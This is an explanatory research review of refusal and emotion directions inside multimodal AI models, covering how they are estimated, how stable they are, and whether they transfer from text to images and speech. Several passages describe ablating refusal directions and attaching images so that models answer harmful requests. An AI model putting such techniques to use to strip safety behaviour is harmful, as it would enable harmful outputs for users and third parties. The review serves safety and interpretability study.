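# Refusal and emotion directions inside multimodal AI models, and whether their geometry predicts behaviour

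## What are refusal and affect directions, and how are they found in a multimodal model?

A refusal direction is a direction in an AI model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input, that separates requests the model declines from requests it answers, or harmful requests from harmless ones. An affect direction separates inputs by an emotion such as fear, or by one of the two dimensions psychologists most often use to arrange emotions: valence (how pleasant an emotion is) and arousal (how energised it is). Researchers estimate these directions from examples, then add them to the activations or remove them while the model runs to see whether its behaviour changes. Most of this work began with text-only chatbots and has since moved to multimodal models, which also take images and sometimes sound.

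Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) developed an early form of the approach in *Representation Engineering*. They extracted vectors for honesty, harmfulness, six basic emotions and other concepts, and used them to monitor and control a model. In one experiment, a happiness vector made a chat model comply more often with harmful requests, which gave researchers an early reason to suspect that affect and refusal are connected. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. In each model they found one direction that controlled refusal. Removing it stopped the model from refusing harmful instructions, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. Later work, including *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* by Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026),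 disputes that refusal involves only one direction.

Applying these methods to multimodal models raises three questions: how the directions differ between model families, how stable they are across different samples of inputs, and whether the angles between them predict behaviour. A model family, such as LLaVA, Qwen-VL, Pixtral or Gemma, is a set of models that share a developer's language decoder and training lineage. If a fear direction lies close to the refusal direction, pushing a model toward fear might also make it refuse more. Angles are easier to compute than behavioural tests are to run, so it would be useful if they predicted behaviour.

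### From pixels to the residual stream

*Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini, 2026) describes a multimodal model as a vision encoder, a projection module and a language decoder. The encoder cuts a picture into patches and turns each patch into a vector of visual features. The projector, usually a small network, converts those vectors to the width the decoder uses. The decoder, a large language model, receives the converted vectors (visual tokens) in one sequence with the text tokens (words or pieces of words) and writes the reply one token at a time. In models that accept sound, an audio encoder usually does for sound what the vision encoder does for pictures.

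*Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) introduced LLaVA, the simplest case, which joins an existing image encoder, CLIP, to an existing chat model with a single matrix. The next version, LLaVA-1.5, replaces the matrix with a two-layer network, which according to *OnceSelect* (2026) maps 1,024 visual features per patch to the decoder's 4,096 dimensions. With patches 14 pixels wide, an image 336 pixels square gives 24 × 24 = 576 visual tokens, often many more than the user's question has.

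In some newer models, image features enter the language model at more than one point. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a projector that compresses each two-by-two block of visual features into one token. Qwen3-VL also takes features from three intermediate levels of the encoder and adds them inside the first three layers of the decoder. Du, Nian and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models*, tested which entry matters by recolouring one object in a photograph at one entry only. In the 8- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL, a change at the ordinary input switched 65 to 74% of the answers about that object's colour, and a change at the deeper entries switched none. In the original DeepStack model, which introduced this design, the deeper entries had the larger effect. Models with similar designs can therefore rely on different entries,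 which is one reason not to expect a direction to be in the same place in every model family.

Inside the decoder, every token has a running vector, its residual stream. Each layer reads this vector and adds to it. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *COSMIC*, write one layer's work on the token at position i as two additions:

x̃ᵢ = xᵢ + Attention(x₁, …, xᵢ)

xᵢ(next layer) = x̃ᵢ + MLP(x̃ᵢ)

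The attention step brings in information from earlier positions, including the visual tokens, and the MLP step (a small feed-forward network) transforms what is already at position i. Each layer adds to the vector rather than replacing it, so anything a researcher adds at one layer stays in the sum that later layers receive, though those layers may cancel it. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL has 36 layers and a stream of 4,096 numbers per token, according to *Where Vision Becomes Text* (2026).

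Any direction is therefore tied to a layer and a token position. For refusal, the usual position is at the very end of the input. Chat models wrap the user's message in a template, and the last few template tokens come after the whole request and just before the reply. D'Incà and colleagues use the final input token. Siu and colleagues compute a candidate direction at each of the last five positions in every layer, which would give 180 candidates in a 36-layer model, and then choose among them using separate validation prompts.

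### The difference in means

The standard way to find a direction is to average the activations over one set of inputs, average them over a contrasting set, and subtract. With μ₁ and μ₀ for the two averages, the direction is

r = (μ₁ − μ₀) / ‖μ₁ − μ₀‖

where the division by the length of the difference makes r a unit vector.

As a made-up example in two dimensions, suppose two requests that a model refuses give the activations (4, 5) and (6, 7), and two that it answers give (1, 3) and (3, 1). The averages are (5, 6) and (2, 2), and their difference is (3, 4). Dividing this by its length, 5, gives the direction r = (0.6, 0.8). The dot product of each activation with r measures how far it lies along that direction. It is 6.4 and 9.2 for the refused requests and 3.0 and 2.6 for the answered ones, so any threshold between 3.0 and 6.4 separates the two groups. The computation is the same in a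 real case, but there are thousands of dimensions and tens or hundreds of prompts, and the result has sampling error.

Emotion vectors take a little more work to find, because with six emotions there is no single opposite to subtract. In *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected stories, photographs of faces and synthetic images for anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. They read activations about two-thirds of the way through the decoder, averaging over each story's tokens from the fiftieth onward and over all of each image's visual tokens. They then subtracted the mean of all six emotions from each emotion's average, removed the main directions along which neutral inputs vary, and normalised the result.

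This recipe takes its direction from the content of the input, whereas a typical refusal direction comes from the last token before the reply. Unless the researcher matches them, the cosine similarity between the two directions is between vectors from different positions, and often from different layers.

The same subtraction also gives the image-conditioning shift, which is the average change in activations when an image is added to the same text.

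### Cosine similarity and what counts as chance

Cosine similarity measures the angle between two directions a and b:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The cosine of two directions is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite, whatever their lengths. The toy direction (0.6, 0.8) has a cosine of 0.6 with the horizontal axis, an angle of about 53 degrees. That is unremarkable in two dimensions, where more than half of all random pairs of directions come at least that close to lying on one line.

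In thousands of dimensions, two random unit vectors a and b are nearly always close to perpendicular. If we rotate the axes so that one lies along a, the cosine of the angle between the vectors is one coordinate of b. The squares of b's d coordinates add up to 1, so each square averages 1/d and a typical coordinate is about 1/√d in size. *A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models* (Yin, Bodin and colleagues, 2026) gives the chance level of the cosine as mean 0, standard deviation 1/√d and expected absolute value √(2/(πd)). For d = 4,096, the standard deviation is 1/64, or about 0.016, and the expected absolute value is about 0.012.

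A cosine of 0.2 is thus almost 13 standard deviations from zero, so coincidence is very unlikely. The two directions are still far from interchangeable, because the angle between them is 78 degrees, only 12 short of perpendicular. If a researcher pushes an activation 10 units along the first direction, it moves 2 units along the second and about 9.8 units perpendicular to it. Cosines of this size are common in practice. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) reports cosines of −0.18 in a Llama model and −0.28 in a Qwen model between a persona vector and the refusal direction, while every comparison with a random vector stayed below 0.05 in absolute value.

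However, a cosine above the random-vector level is only weak evidence that two directions are related, because the way researchers build directions can itself raise or lower the cosine. If three group averages are equally far apart, they form an equilateral triangle, and the two differences that start from a shared corner meet at 60 degrees, a cosine of 0.5, even if nothing else connects the groups. Joad and colleagues measured most of their refusal directions against one shared pool of benign prompts, so the design alone should make those directions somewhat similar. Subtracting a common mean instead lowers the cosines. The six emotion vectors of Xing and colleagues sum to zero before normalisation, and if they are about equally long, their cosines must average about −0.2. A cosine of −0.2 between fear and happiness in such a set would not be evidence of any special relationship between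 the two.

### Two contrasts for refusal

Researchers use "refusal direction" for the results of two different subtractions. The first compares harmful requests with harmless ones. Siu and colleagues do this with 180 training prompts of each kind, and D'Incà and colleagues do nearly the same, but keep only the unsafe prompts that the model refused and the safe ones that it accepted. The second compares harmful requests that the model refused with harmful requests that it answered. *ALTSTEER* (2026), a steering method that aims for constructive alternatives to flat refusals, uses the second subtraction so that features of harmful content appear on both sides and largely cancel.

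A line of algebra shows how the two are related. Write HR for the average activation on harmful requests that the model refused, HA for harmful requests that it answered, and BA for benign requests that it answered. Then

HR − BA = (HR − HA) + (HA − BA)

The left side is the harmful-versus-harmless contrast when the model behaves as intended. The first bracket on the right is the refused-versus-answered contrast. The second is the difference between harmful and harmless requests when the model answers both, such as topic, vocabulary and perhaps an internal estimate of harm. The two methods give the same direction only if the second bracket is negligible or points the same way as the first.

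How much the two directions differ seems to depend on the model and the data. Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, computed both in eight models and found cosines that were 76% to 97% of the highest value sampling noise would allow. They call the correspondence approximate. Joad and colleagues found a cosine of about 0.47 in Gemma-2-9B on their main training data. Noise explains little of that lower figure, since independent estimates of either direction had an average cosine of at least 0.86. The two studies used different prompts, layers and models, and it is hard to tell which of these matters most.

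Joad and colleagues also computed a direction from benign prompts alone, by subtracting the model's activations on prompts it answered from its activations on prompts it wrongly refused. This direction had a cosine of only about 0.10 with the harmful-versus-harmless direction. The cosine should have been much larger if the harmful-versus-harmless direction represented refusal itself. The exact figure deserves some caution because there were fewer examples of benign refusal and the resulting direction was less consistent.

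The token position at which activations are measured also matters. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) reports that activations at the last token of the user's instruction cluster by whether the request is harmful, while those at the last token of the chat template cluster by whether the model refuses. A direction found by contrasting harmful and harmless requests at the last instruction token may therefore have little to do with the model's decision to refuse.

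The refused-versus-answered contrast seems closer to what refusal means, but it requires harmful requests that the model answered, and well-trained models answer few. In ordinary conversation, Rodríguez and colleagues could estimate this direction reliably in only two of their eight models, so they used the harmful-versus-harmless direction instead for much of their analysis. Many published refusal directions also come from the harmful-versus-harmless contrast, so a comparison between two papers should begin by checking which contrast each one used.

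### Steering, ablation and the matched random control

A direction that separates two sets of inputs shows a correlation. Zou and colleagues distinguish this from the causal evidence that comes from changing the activations and observing the behaviour. Steering adds a multiple of the direction:

x′ = x + αr

Ablation removes the component that lies along it:

x′ = x − (x · r) r

In the toy example, steering the answered request (3, 1) with α = 5 moves it to (6, 5), among the refused requests. Ablating r from the same point gives (1.44, −1.08), whose dot product with r is zero.

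Values of α can't be compared directly across models, because models differ in how large their activations are. To induce refusals, Joad and colleagues used α = 100 in Gemma-2-9B and 2.5 in Llama-3-8B. Xing and colleagues instead set the steering strength as a fraction of the average length of the residual stream vectors at the chosen layer, which makes strengths easier to compare across model families.

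A large enough push in any direction will disturb a model, and may make it refuse more or less often for reasons unrelated to the concept under study. Researchers check for this with a matched random control, repeating the intervention with a random direction of equal size. In a test of defences, Yin and colleagues took harmful requests that LLaVA-1.5-7B always refused as plain text and attached images from collections of attacks on such models, which lowered the refusal rate to 15.9%. Subtracting the image-conditioning shift at layer 16 raised the rate to 61.9%. Subtracting a random vector of the same length left it at 15.9%, so the recovery came from the direction and not from the size of the disturbance. The amount of recovery is less certain, because these rates come from matching stock refusal phrases at the start of the reply. When a language model judged the replies instead, the average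 gain over all 15 combinations of model and layer shrank from 41 percentage points to 8, mainly because the judge already counted most of the untreated replies as refusals. The random control still had almost no effect.

Matching the size of the change to a random control needs particular care with ablation. A random direction in 4,096 dimensions accounts for only about 1.6% of an activation's length, so projecting it out barely changes the activation, and finding that this does no harm proves little. Yin and colleagues avoid the problem by fixing the length of the vector they subtract.

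Random directions are just as useful for checking measurements made without intervening on the model. Rodríguez and colleagues compared requests put to a model in conversation with the same requests put to it as an agent with software tools. In most of their models, 81 to 100% of the requests scored lower on the harm direction in the tool setting, which might suggest that the models represented the requests as less harmful. They then measured the same shift along 400 random directions, relative to the ordinary spread along each. The shift along the harm direction ranked between the 26th and 60th percentile in every model, so it was about as large as the shift along a typical random direction.

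## How is the stability of a direction measured?

A direction is an estimate, so a researcher who computes a refusal direction from 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts would get a somewhat different one from another 200 prompts. Its angle to a fear direction would change too. We need to know how much both directions would change if they were measured again before asking what the angle between them predicts.

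Researchers usually measure a direction's stability by finding the direction again after changing something, then computing the cosine similarity between the old direction and the new one. They can draw new examples from the same collection, rerun a training procedure with another random seed, switch to prompts from another source, read a different layer, or repeat the measurement after further training has changed the model. A direction that is very stable under one of these changes can be unstable under another. Sampling noise affects all of these comparisons, so this section covers it first.

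### The split-half cosine

The simplest test is to split the examples at random into two halves, compute the direction from each half, and take the cosine between the two directions. The expected value of this split-half cosine depends on how far apart the two classes are, how widely the examples spread within each class, and how many examples there are.

Let δ be the true difference between the class means and s = ‖δ‖² its squared length. The first half of the data gives the estimate δ + e, where e is the sampling error, and the second half gives δ + e′. The mean of n examples misses the true class mean by a squared distance that averages V/n, where V is the total variance of the class (the variances of all dimensions added up). The errors of the two class means add, so the expected squared length of e is

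N = V₁/n₁ + V₀/n₀

The errors in the two halves are independent and average to zero. In the dot product of the two estimates, every term that contains an error therefore averages out and only s remains. The errors do add to the length of each estimate, whose squared length averages s + N. Dividing the dot product by the lengths gives

r ≈ s / (s + N)

The result is approximate because it divides one average by another, but it is close when the noise spreads over many dimensions.

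Suppose s = 1 and the variances of the two classes sum to 50. With 100 examples per class in each half, N = 50/100 = 0.5 and the expected cosine is 1/1.5, or 0.67. With 500 per class, N falls to 0.1 and the cosine rises to 0.91.

Researchers normally use the direction from all their data, which is more reliable than the direction from either half. Doubling the sample halves N, and a little algebra turns s/(s + N/2) into

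2r / (1 + r)

This is the Spearman–Brown formula from psychometrics. It raises 0.67 to 0.80 and 0.91 to 0.95. The raised values are the expected cosines between the full-sample direction and one from a fresh sample of the same size, and they serve as the direction's reliability.

Noise also affects the cosine between two different directions, such as refusal and fear. It lengthens both vectors without adding to their dot product, so the observed cosine is too close to zero. Dividing by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities corrects for this:

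corrected cosine = observed cosine / √(r₁r₂)

If the observed cosine is 0.35 and the reliabilities are 0.7 and 0.9, the corrected cosine is 0.35 divided by the square root of 0.7 × 0.9, or about 0.44. With reliabilities of at least 0.86, correction raises the cosine between Joad and colleagues' two kinds of refusal direction from 0.47 to at most 0.55.

The correction assumes that the two directions have independent errors. If a researcher subtracts the same pool of harmless prompts to get both, the same error enters both vectors and raises their cosine, and the correction then magnifies that increase. The correction can also give impossible values when the reliabilities are low. If both are 0.3, it turns an observed cosine of 0.35 into 1.17, but a cosine cannot exceed 1.

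### Tests that use the same examples twice

Many published stability figures come from overlapping samples, which give higher cosines than split halves do. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested how many examples a steering vector needs to become stable. The test used layer 13 of Llama-2-7B-Chat and 36 datasets, each about a different behaviour or personality trait. For each dataset, Braun computed a reference vector from 500 pairs of contrasting answers. He then drew random subsets of 15 to 150 pairs, with 25 trials at each size, and compared each subset's vector with the reference. For most datasets, the cosine exceeded 0.9 with 100 pairs and 0.95 with 150. The vectors converged faster for behaviours that were easier to steer.

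However, Braun drew the subsets from the same 500 pairs that produced the reference, so they share some of its error, which raises the cosine. We can estimate this effect by repeating the derivation above with the variance of the paired differences in place of the summed class variances. A dataset that scores 0.90 with 100 pairs in this test would score about 0.85 against a separate reference of 500 pairs. Two separate samples of 100 pairs would have a cosine of only about 0.76, because both vectors are noisy. A score of 0.95 with 150 pairs corresponds to about 0.86 between separate samples of that size. Braun's default of 250 pairs still looks adequate for most of the datasets, with an expected cosine of roughly 0.9 between separate samples, but 100 pairs is less safe than the published curve suggests.

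Bootstrapping has a similar problem. It simulates new data by drawing examples from the existing sample with replacement, so each resample repeats some examples and omits others. The estimates from these resamples scatter around the original estimate, so they share whatever error it contains. The table compares the four designs for the worked example above, with 100 examples per class and N = 0.5. The last column gives the expected cosine when the two classes have the same true mean and the "direction" is pure noise.

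| Comparison | Expected cosine | Worked example | Pure noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate samples of 100 | s/(s + N) | 0.67 | 0 |
| A sample of 100 and the 500 that contain it | √((s + N/5)/(s + N)) | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Two bootstrap resamples of one sample of 100 | (s + N)/(s + 2N) | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| A bootstrap resample and the original 100 | √((s + N)/(s + 2N)) | 0.87 | 0.71 |

*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) reports bootstrap cosines for refusal directions at each layer of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B. They stay above 0.9 except in the early and middle layers of the post-trained Qwen3-8B models, where they are 0.7 to 0.8. If these are cosines between pairs of resamples, 0.9 corresponds to a cosine of about 0.89 between directions estimated from independent samples, and 0.7 to 0.8 corresponds to 0.57 to 0.75. If they are cosines with the original estimate, the Qwen figures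 are not far above what pure noise would give. The paper also found that interventions in Qwen's early layers had unstable effects, which is a separate reason to distrust directions from those layers.

A refusal direction can be stable with few examples when the prompts are alike. Joad and colleagues repeatedly drew 32 harmful prompts that the model refused and 32 benign prompts that it answered, all from one category of request, and computed a direction from each draw. The cosines within a category were typically 0.95 or more. By the formula, this would mean a summed variance of less than twice the squared distance between the means, compared with 50 times in the worked example. Some of the draws may share prompts, which would raise the cosines. The cosines between categories were systematically lower, so a direction could be stable within one category and still differ noticeably from the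 direction for another.

### New seeds and new sources of prompts

Once the examples are fixed, the difference in means involves no randomness, but a direction found by an optimiser can depend on the random seed. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) trained a direction that summarises the preferences shared by 941 users. They trained it in a reward model, which scores replies by how much people are likely to prefer them. After 1,500 training steps, directions from ten seeds had an average cosine of 0.82, with some pairs as low as 0.68. After 10,000 steps the average was 0.9999. The early disagreement came from stopping too soon, and accuracy on held-out data would not have shown this, because it hardly changed between 1,500 and 10,000 steps (0.680 against 0.681).

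Changing the source of the examples is a harder test of stability than drawing more from the same source. Eldagla and colleagues gave two language models identical instructions to write contrasting texts for six concepts, then computed a vector for each concept from each model's texts. Split-half cosines within one model's texts averaged about 0.95, but the cosine between vectors from the two models' texts averaged 0.67. It was 0.95 for creativity but −0.25 for repetition, where the two vectors pointed in partly opposite directions even though both sets of texts looked correct on inspection. Correcting for noise would barely change these numbers.

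The wording of the prompts can have just as large an effect. Braun built vectors for the same behaviours from seven prompt formats, which differed in whether they included an instruction, worked examples or a ready-made answer. The cosines between formats ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. Some of this variation comes from token position, because the researcher reads the activations one step later when a format ends in an answer token. But the three formats without a ready-made answer also had cosines of only 0.32 to 0.44 with each other. The two of these that included an instruction were among the quickest to converge, and for most datasets ten pairs were enough to reach a cosine above 0.95 with the full-data vector. A high split-half cosine can therefore mean only that the researcher has precisely measured the effect of one wording.

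This is a particular danger for emotion vectors, since researchers usually get the examples from one image collection, one story generator or one set of voices. With speech, a fairer test puts different speakers in the two halves of the examples, so that the vectors cannot agree merely because both halves contain the same voices.

### The same function from a different vector

Two directions fitted to different data can have a low cosine similarity and still give similar results. Eldagla and colleagues split their 941 users into two non-overlapping groups and fitted a shared preference direction to each. The cosine between the two directions was only 0.37, but their scores on the same held-out pairs of replies correlated at 0.92. On the second group's held-out pairs, the first group's direction was right 67.0% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the second group's own direction.

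This is possible because the cosine gives all dimensions of the activation space equal weight, while the scores depend mostly on the dimensions in which the data vary. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the data, the correlation between the scores along directions a and b is

aᵀΣb / √(aᵀΣa · bᵀΣb)

The vectors a = (3, 2) and b = (3, −2) have a cosine of 5/13, or 0.38. If the data vary independently along the two axes, with a variance of 10 along the first and 1 along the second, the correlation between scores along a and scores along b is (90 − 4)/(90 + 4), or 0.91. The correlation is high because the vectors differ only along the second axis, where the data vary little, so the difference has little effect on the scores.

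Even when scores are stable, steering may not be. Steering can push activations along an axis on which they rarely vary naturally, and later layers may react to the push. To check whether steering is stable, a researcher has to repeat the intervention with directions computed from separate samples.

Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, measured split-half stability for a behaviour somewhat like refusal. Llama-3.3-70B answered 42 of 100 mildly awkward requests with a clarifying question when it could have done the task. Jalal-Kamali split the requests into halves, found a direction for the behaviour from each half by difference in means, and tested each direction on the other half. The cosine between the two directions was 0.82. Ablating the first direction reduced clarifying questions from 21 to 9 out of 50, and ablating the second reduced them from 23 to 5. Ablating random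 directions left the counts at 19 and 23, though it changed the wording of most replies. Both the direction and its effect on behaviour replicated across the halves, at least for this one model and behaviour.

In the same experiment, the stability of the direction depended heavily on the estimator. Ridge regression, which penalises large weights, found directions that separated the two kinds of request on held-out items about as well as the difference in means did. But the cosine between its two directions was 0.29, against 0.82 for the difference in means. Both methods yield usable classifiers at this sample size, but the ridge regression vector would be a poor choice for measuring an angle to some other direction, because its own direction is mostly noise.

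### Is there one correct steering vector?

More data reduces sampling noise, but it does not show that the resulting vector is the only one with its effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* that other vectors have the same effect. For small pushes, adding αv at one layer changes the model's output scores by about αJv, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the scores with respect to that layer's activations. If Ju = 0 for some nonzero vector u, then v and v + u change the output equally, and no behavioural test can distinguish them. There are infinitely many such vectors u whenever J has a nonzero null space (the set of vectors it sends to zero).

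The argument is sound for small pushes on one prompt. J differs between prompts, though, so v and v + u are interchangeable in general only if u is in the null space of J for every prompt. Venkatesh and Kurapath assume this without proving it. They estimate the size of the null space from how activations vary over 200 prompts, and find 57 to 63 effective dimensions out of 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B. But 200 prompts can show at most 199 dimensions of variation, and pushing along a direction in which activations rarely vary can still affect the output. The two researchers acknowledge that they have not verified the link between variation in activations and effect on the output.

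Their experiments support a weaker claim, that adding a perpendicular vector has little effect on the trait being measured. They steered Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B for five traits, such as formality and politeness, with and without a random perpendicular vector added to the steering vector. Automatic classifiers measured almost the same amount of the trait either way, with an average difference of about 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations. But the added vector still changed the models' next-token scores. When it was as long as the steering vector, it moved them 54% to 105% as far as the steering vector did.

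Another test compared the difference in means with the main direction of variation in the same activations. The cosines between these vectors ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, and the trait scores again differed little. This result is hard to interpret because the effect sizes compare the two vectors with each other and not with an unsteered model, so the scores would also differ little if neither vector changed the trait.

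Successful steering is weak evidence that a vector is the model's own representation of a concept. Part of the angle between a refusal direction and an emotion direction may also come from components that influence neither behaviour. A split-half cosine cannot detect these components, because they may recur in every sample.

### Splitting dimensions instead of examples

*Geometric Stability* (Raju, 2026) introduces Shesha, a score for how consistently different dimensions of the activation vectors rank the distances between inputs. It splits the dimensions into two random halves, whereas a split-half cosine splits the inputs. It then calculates the distance between every pair of inputs using each half of the dimensions, and the rank correlation between the two sets of distances. The score is the average correlation over many random splits, usually 30. A value near 1 means that either half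 of the dimensions is enough to tell which inputs are similar.

The Shesha score depends on the choice of axes. Raju rotated one set of activations so that its axes lined up with the main directions of variation. The rotation preserved every distance and angle between the full vectors, but the score fell from 0.90 to nearly zero. Such a rotation does not change the cosines between directions, so a high Shesha score cannot show that a refusal direction would reappear in a new sample of prompts.

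The score is more useful for analyses that use only some of a model's dimensions. Raju trained classifiers on random halves of the features of 170 vision models. On five of six datasets, accuracy varied less between halves for models with higher scores, after controlling for how well each model suited the task. The score does not track general quality, though. DINOv2, a family of image encoders that transfers well to new tasks, was in the bottom quarter for stability on five of the six datasets.

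### Drift during training

A refusal direction also has to keep working after the model changes, since developers keep fine-tuning their models and may want to keep using an old direction as a monitor or a defence. Arditi and colleagues took refusal directions from chat models and applied them to the corresponding base models, which had not been trained to refuse. In the base models, activations on harmful prompts already had a high cosine similarity with the direction, and activations on harmless prompts had a low one. They concluded that safety training uses an existing representation. This is evidence that the direction's function is stable, since the chat model's direction also separates harmful from harmless prompts in the base model. It does not show how close a direction estimated from the base model would be to the chat model's direction.

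In *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, Du, Fan and colleagues (2025) measured how far the refusal direction moves during fine-tuning. They fine-tuned Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 for ten epochs (passes through the training data) on a mixture of reasoning problems and ordinary dialogue. At several checkpoints, they recomputed the refusal direction in every layer and took its cosine with the original. The direction drifted in all three models, most sharply in the first epoch. The drift tended to grow with depth in the Llama models, while in Qwen2 it was largest in the middle layers but also considerable in the deep ones.

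The cosine between directions from two checkpoints must be compared with a baseline before it can be taken as evidence of drift. If two samples of prompts give a cosine of 0.8 in the unchanged model, then 0.8 between an old and a new checkpoint may be only sampling noise. Using the same prompts at both checkpoints removes some of this noise, because the two directions share much of the sampling error, but the split-half cosine is then no longer the right baseline. It is cleaner to compute the old direction from one half of the prompts and the new direction from the other half, then compare their cosine with the split-half cosines within each checkpoint.

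If refusal occupies several dimensions, single directions can be misleading, because two sets of vectors can span the same space while no vector in one set matches any in the other. *RefusalGuard* (2026), a fine-tuning method designed to preserve refusal, therefore compares whole subspaces. With k perpendicular unit vectors in the columns of B₀ before training and of Bₜ after it, the drift is

1 − (1/k) ‖B₀ᵀBₜ‖*

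where the starred norm adds up the cosines of the angles between the two subspaces. The drift is 0 if the subspaces coincide and 1 if they are perpendicular. With two dimensions, of which one stays put and the other turns by 90 degrees, it is 0.5. *RefusalGuard* also separates this change from a second one, in which the subspace stays where it is but harmful prompts no longer produce activations that lie along it. A monitor that uses the old direction could fail in either case, and the cosine between old and new directions would reveal only the first.

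Du, Fan and colleagues also tested whether drift contributes to the loss of safety that often follows fine-tuning. They added a term to the training objective that penalised changes in each training example's projection onto the original refusal direction. A light penalty reduced both the drift and the loss of refusals without making the model worse at the new tasks. A penalty about ten times as heavy made the model safer still, but the model learned the new tasks less well. The results fit their view that drift is one cause of the lost safety, but a matched control would make them more convincing. Penalising movement along any direction keeps the model closer to its starting point, and that alone might preserve some refusals.

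## Does a refusal direction found in text also work when the request contains images or sound?

A model that refuses a harmful request in text may answer it once the user attaches an image. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) compared refusals in ten vision-language models with different images attached. Five of the models refused more than 90% of harmful text requests whatever the image, but Qwen2.5-VL-7B's refusal rate fell from 90.7% with text alone to 76.9% with a harmful image. When only the image was harmful, nine of the ten models refused less than 26% of the time. Some of those answers are probably acceptable, since a harmless question about a harmful picture can have a harmless answer. Refusal rates rose to between 10% and 60% when the image contained harmful writing, so the models seem to react more readily to harmful words than to harmful pictures.

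One possible explanation is that each modality has its own refusal mechanism, and that safety training, which is mostly in text, strengthened only the one for text. Refusal directions computed separately from text, images and speech should then have low cosine similarities, and steering along the text direction should have little effect on whether the model refuses image requests. The modalities may instead share one direction, but with harmful requests in images or sound less distinct from harmless ones along it. Then the directions should be similar and steering along the text direction should still affect refusal of image requests, but a threshold that separates harmful from harmless text would often misclassify requests in images or sound.

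### How similar are the directions from different modalities?

*Safety Geometry Collapse in Multimodal LLMs and Adaptive Drift Correction* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compared refusal directions across input formats in three models that accept text, images and sound: Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, MiniCPM-o-4.5 and Qwen3-Omni-30B-A3B. It used Omni-SafetyBench, which presents the same 972 harmful requests in many formats, and computed a separate refusal direction for each format. The directions were highly similar in all three models, especially at the final layer. Because every format contains the same requests, some of the similarity may come from shared topics rather than from refusal.

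*Omni-Safety under Cross-Modality Conflict* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, the refusal direction from text had a cosine of 0.94 with the direction from images, 0.97 with the one from speech and 0.90 with the one from video. Unrelated directions would give about 0.01. However, the images and videos showed each request as black text on a white background, and the audio was the same request read aloud. The model evidently treats a harmful sentence much the same way as text, pixels or speech. The figures are weaker evidence about harmful photographs that contain no words.

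High cosines do not show that the text direction has the same effect in another modality. Foo and Lee (2026) tested this for speech in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*. They paired 588 harmful requests with harmless prompts on the same subjects and converted all of them to synthetic speech. They then computed one refusal direction in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B from the speech and another from the same prompts as text. They measured the model's tendency to refuse by comparing its scores for words that typically open a refusal with those for words that typically open an answer. When the model processed speech, ablating the text direction reduced this tendency 99% as much as ablating the speech direction did. When it processed text, ablating the speech direction reduced the tendency 73% as much as ablating the text direction did. Ablating random directions had almost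 no effect.

These results favour a shared direction, at least for speech. The cosine between the two directions was 0.76, but a cosine is the same whichever direction comes first, so the angle could not have predicted that one transfer would be nearly complete and the other would not.

Across five audio models from three families, Foo and Lee found the largest effects in the middle and late layers of the language decoder. Ablating the directions they tested at the interface between the audio encoder and the decoder changed little. This fits the idea that speech models inherit refusal from their language decoders. But the harmless prompts came from templates and the harmful ones did not, so the refusal direction partly reflects phrasing. When Foo and Lee recomputed it with naturally worded harmless prompts, the effect in Qwen fell from 7.1 units to 1.8. The first-word scores also don't always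 predict the full reply. Ablation changed the scores by similar amounts in Qwen and DeSTA2.5, but it turned 75% of Qwen's refusals into harmful answers and none of DeSTA2.5's.

A model could use different neurons to detect harm in text and in images, even if both sets write to the same refusal direction. *Compositional Unalignment* (2026) cites evidence that models share individual safety neurons unevenly across modalities.

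### Modality drift and Safety Geometry Collapse

If the direction is shared, something else must explain why the model fails to refuse. Guo and colleagues propose that images and sound move activations into a region where the refusal direction no longer separates inputs well, which they call Safety Geometry Collapse.

The measurement starts with a refusal direction, r, computed from text alone by contrasting refused requests with answered ones. The requests come from AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful instructions, and the average for answered requests may be based on only a few examples.

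Modality drift is the average change in activations when the same request moves from text to another format. Guo and colleagues average this change over 472 requests in all their formats, then remove the part that lies along the refusal direction:

g₀ = average of h(other format) − h(text)

g = g₀ − (g₀ · r / ‖r‖²) r

The result, g, is perpendicular to r. For each input, h · r measures how far it lies toward refusal, and h · g measures how far it has shifted from text.

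Conditional refusal separability measures how well the refusal coordinate separates refused requests from answered ones among inputs with similar drift. The researchers take all harmful inputs within a narrow range of drift and calculate a silhouette score for each. If a is an input's average distance from the others in its own group and b is its average distance from the other group, the score is

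(b − a) / max(a, b)

Separability is the average of these scores. Suppose two refused requests have refusal coordinates of 8 and 10, and two answered ones have 2 and 4. The average score is 0.66. If the refused requests move to 5 and 7 and the answered ones to 4 and 6, the groups overlap and the average falls to −0.25. The direction r is the same in both cases, but in the second it no longer separates the groups.

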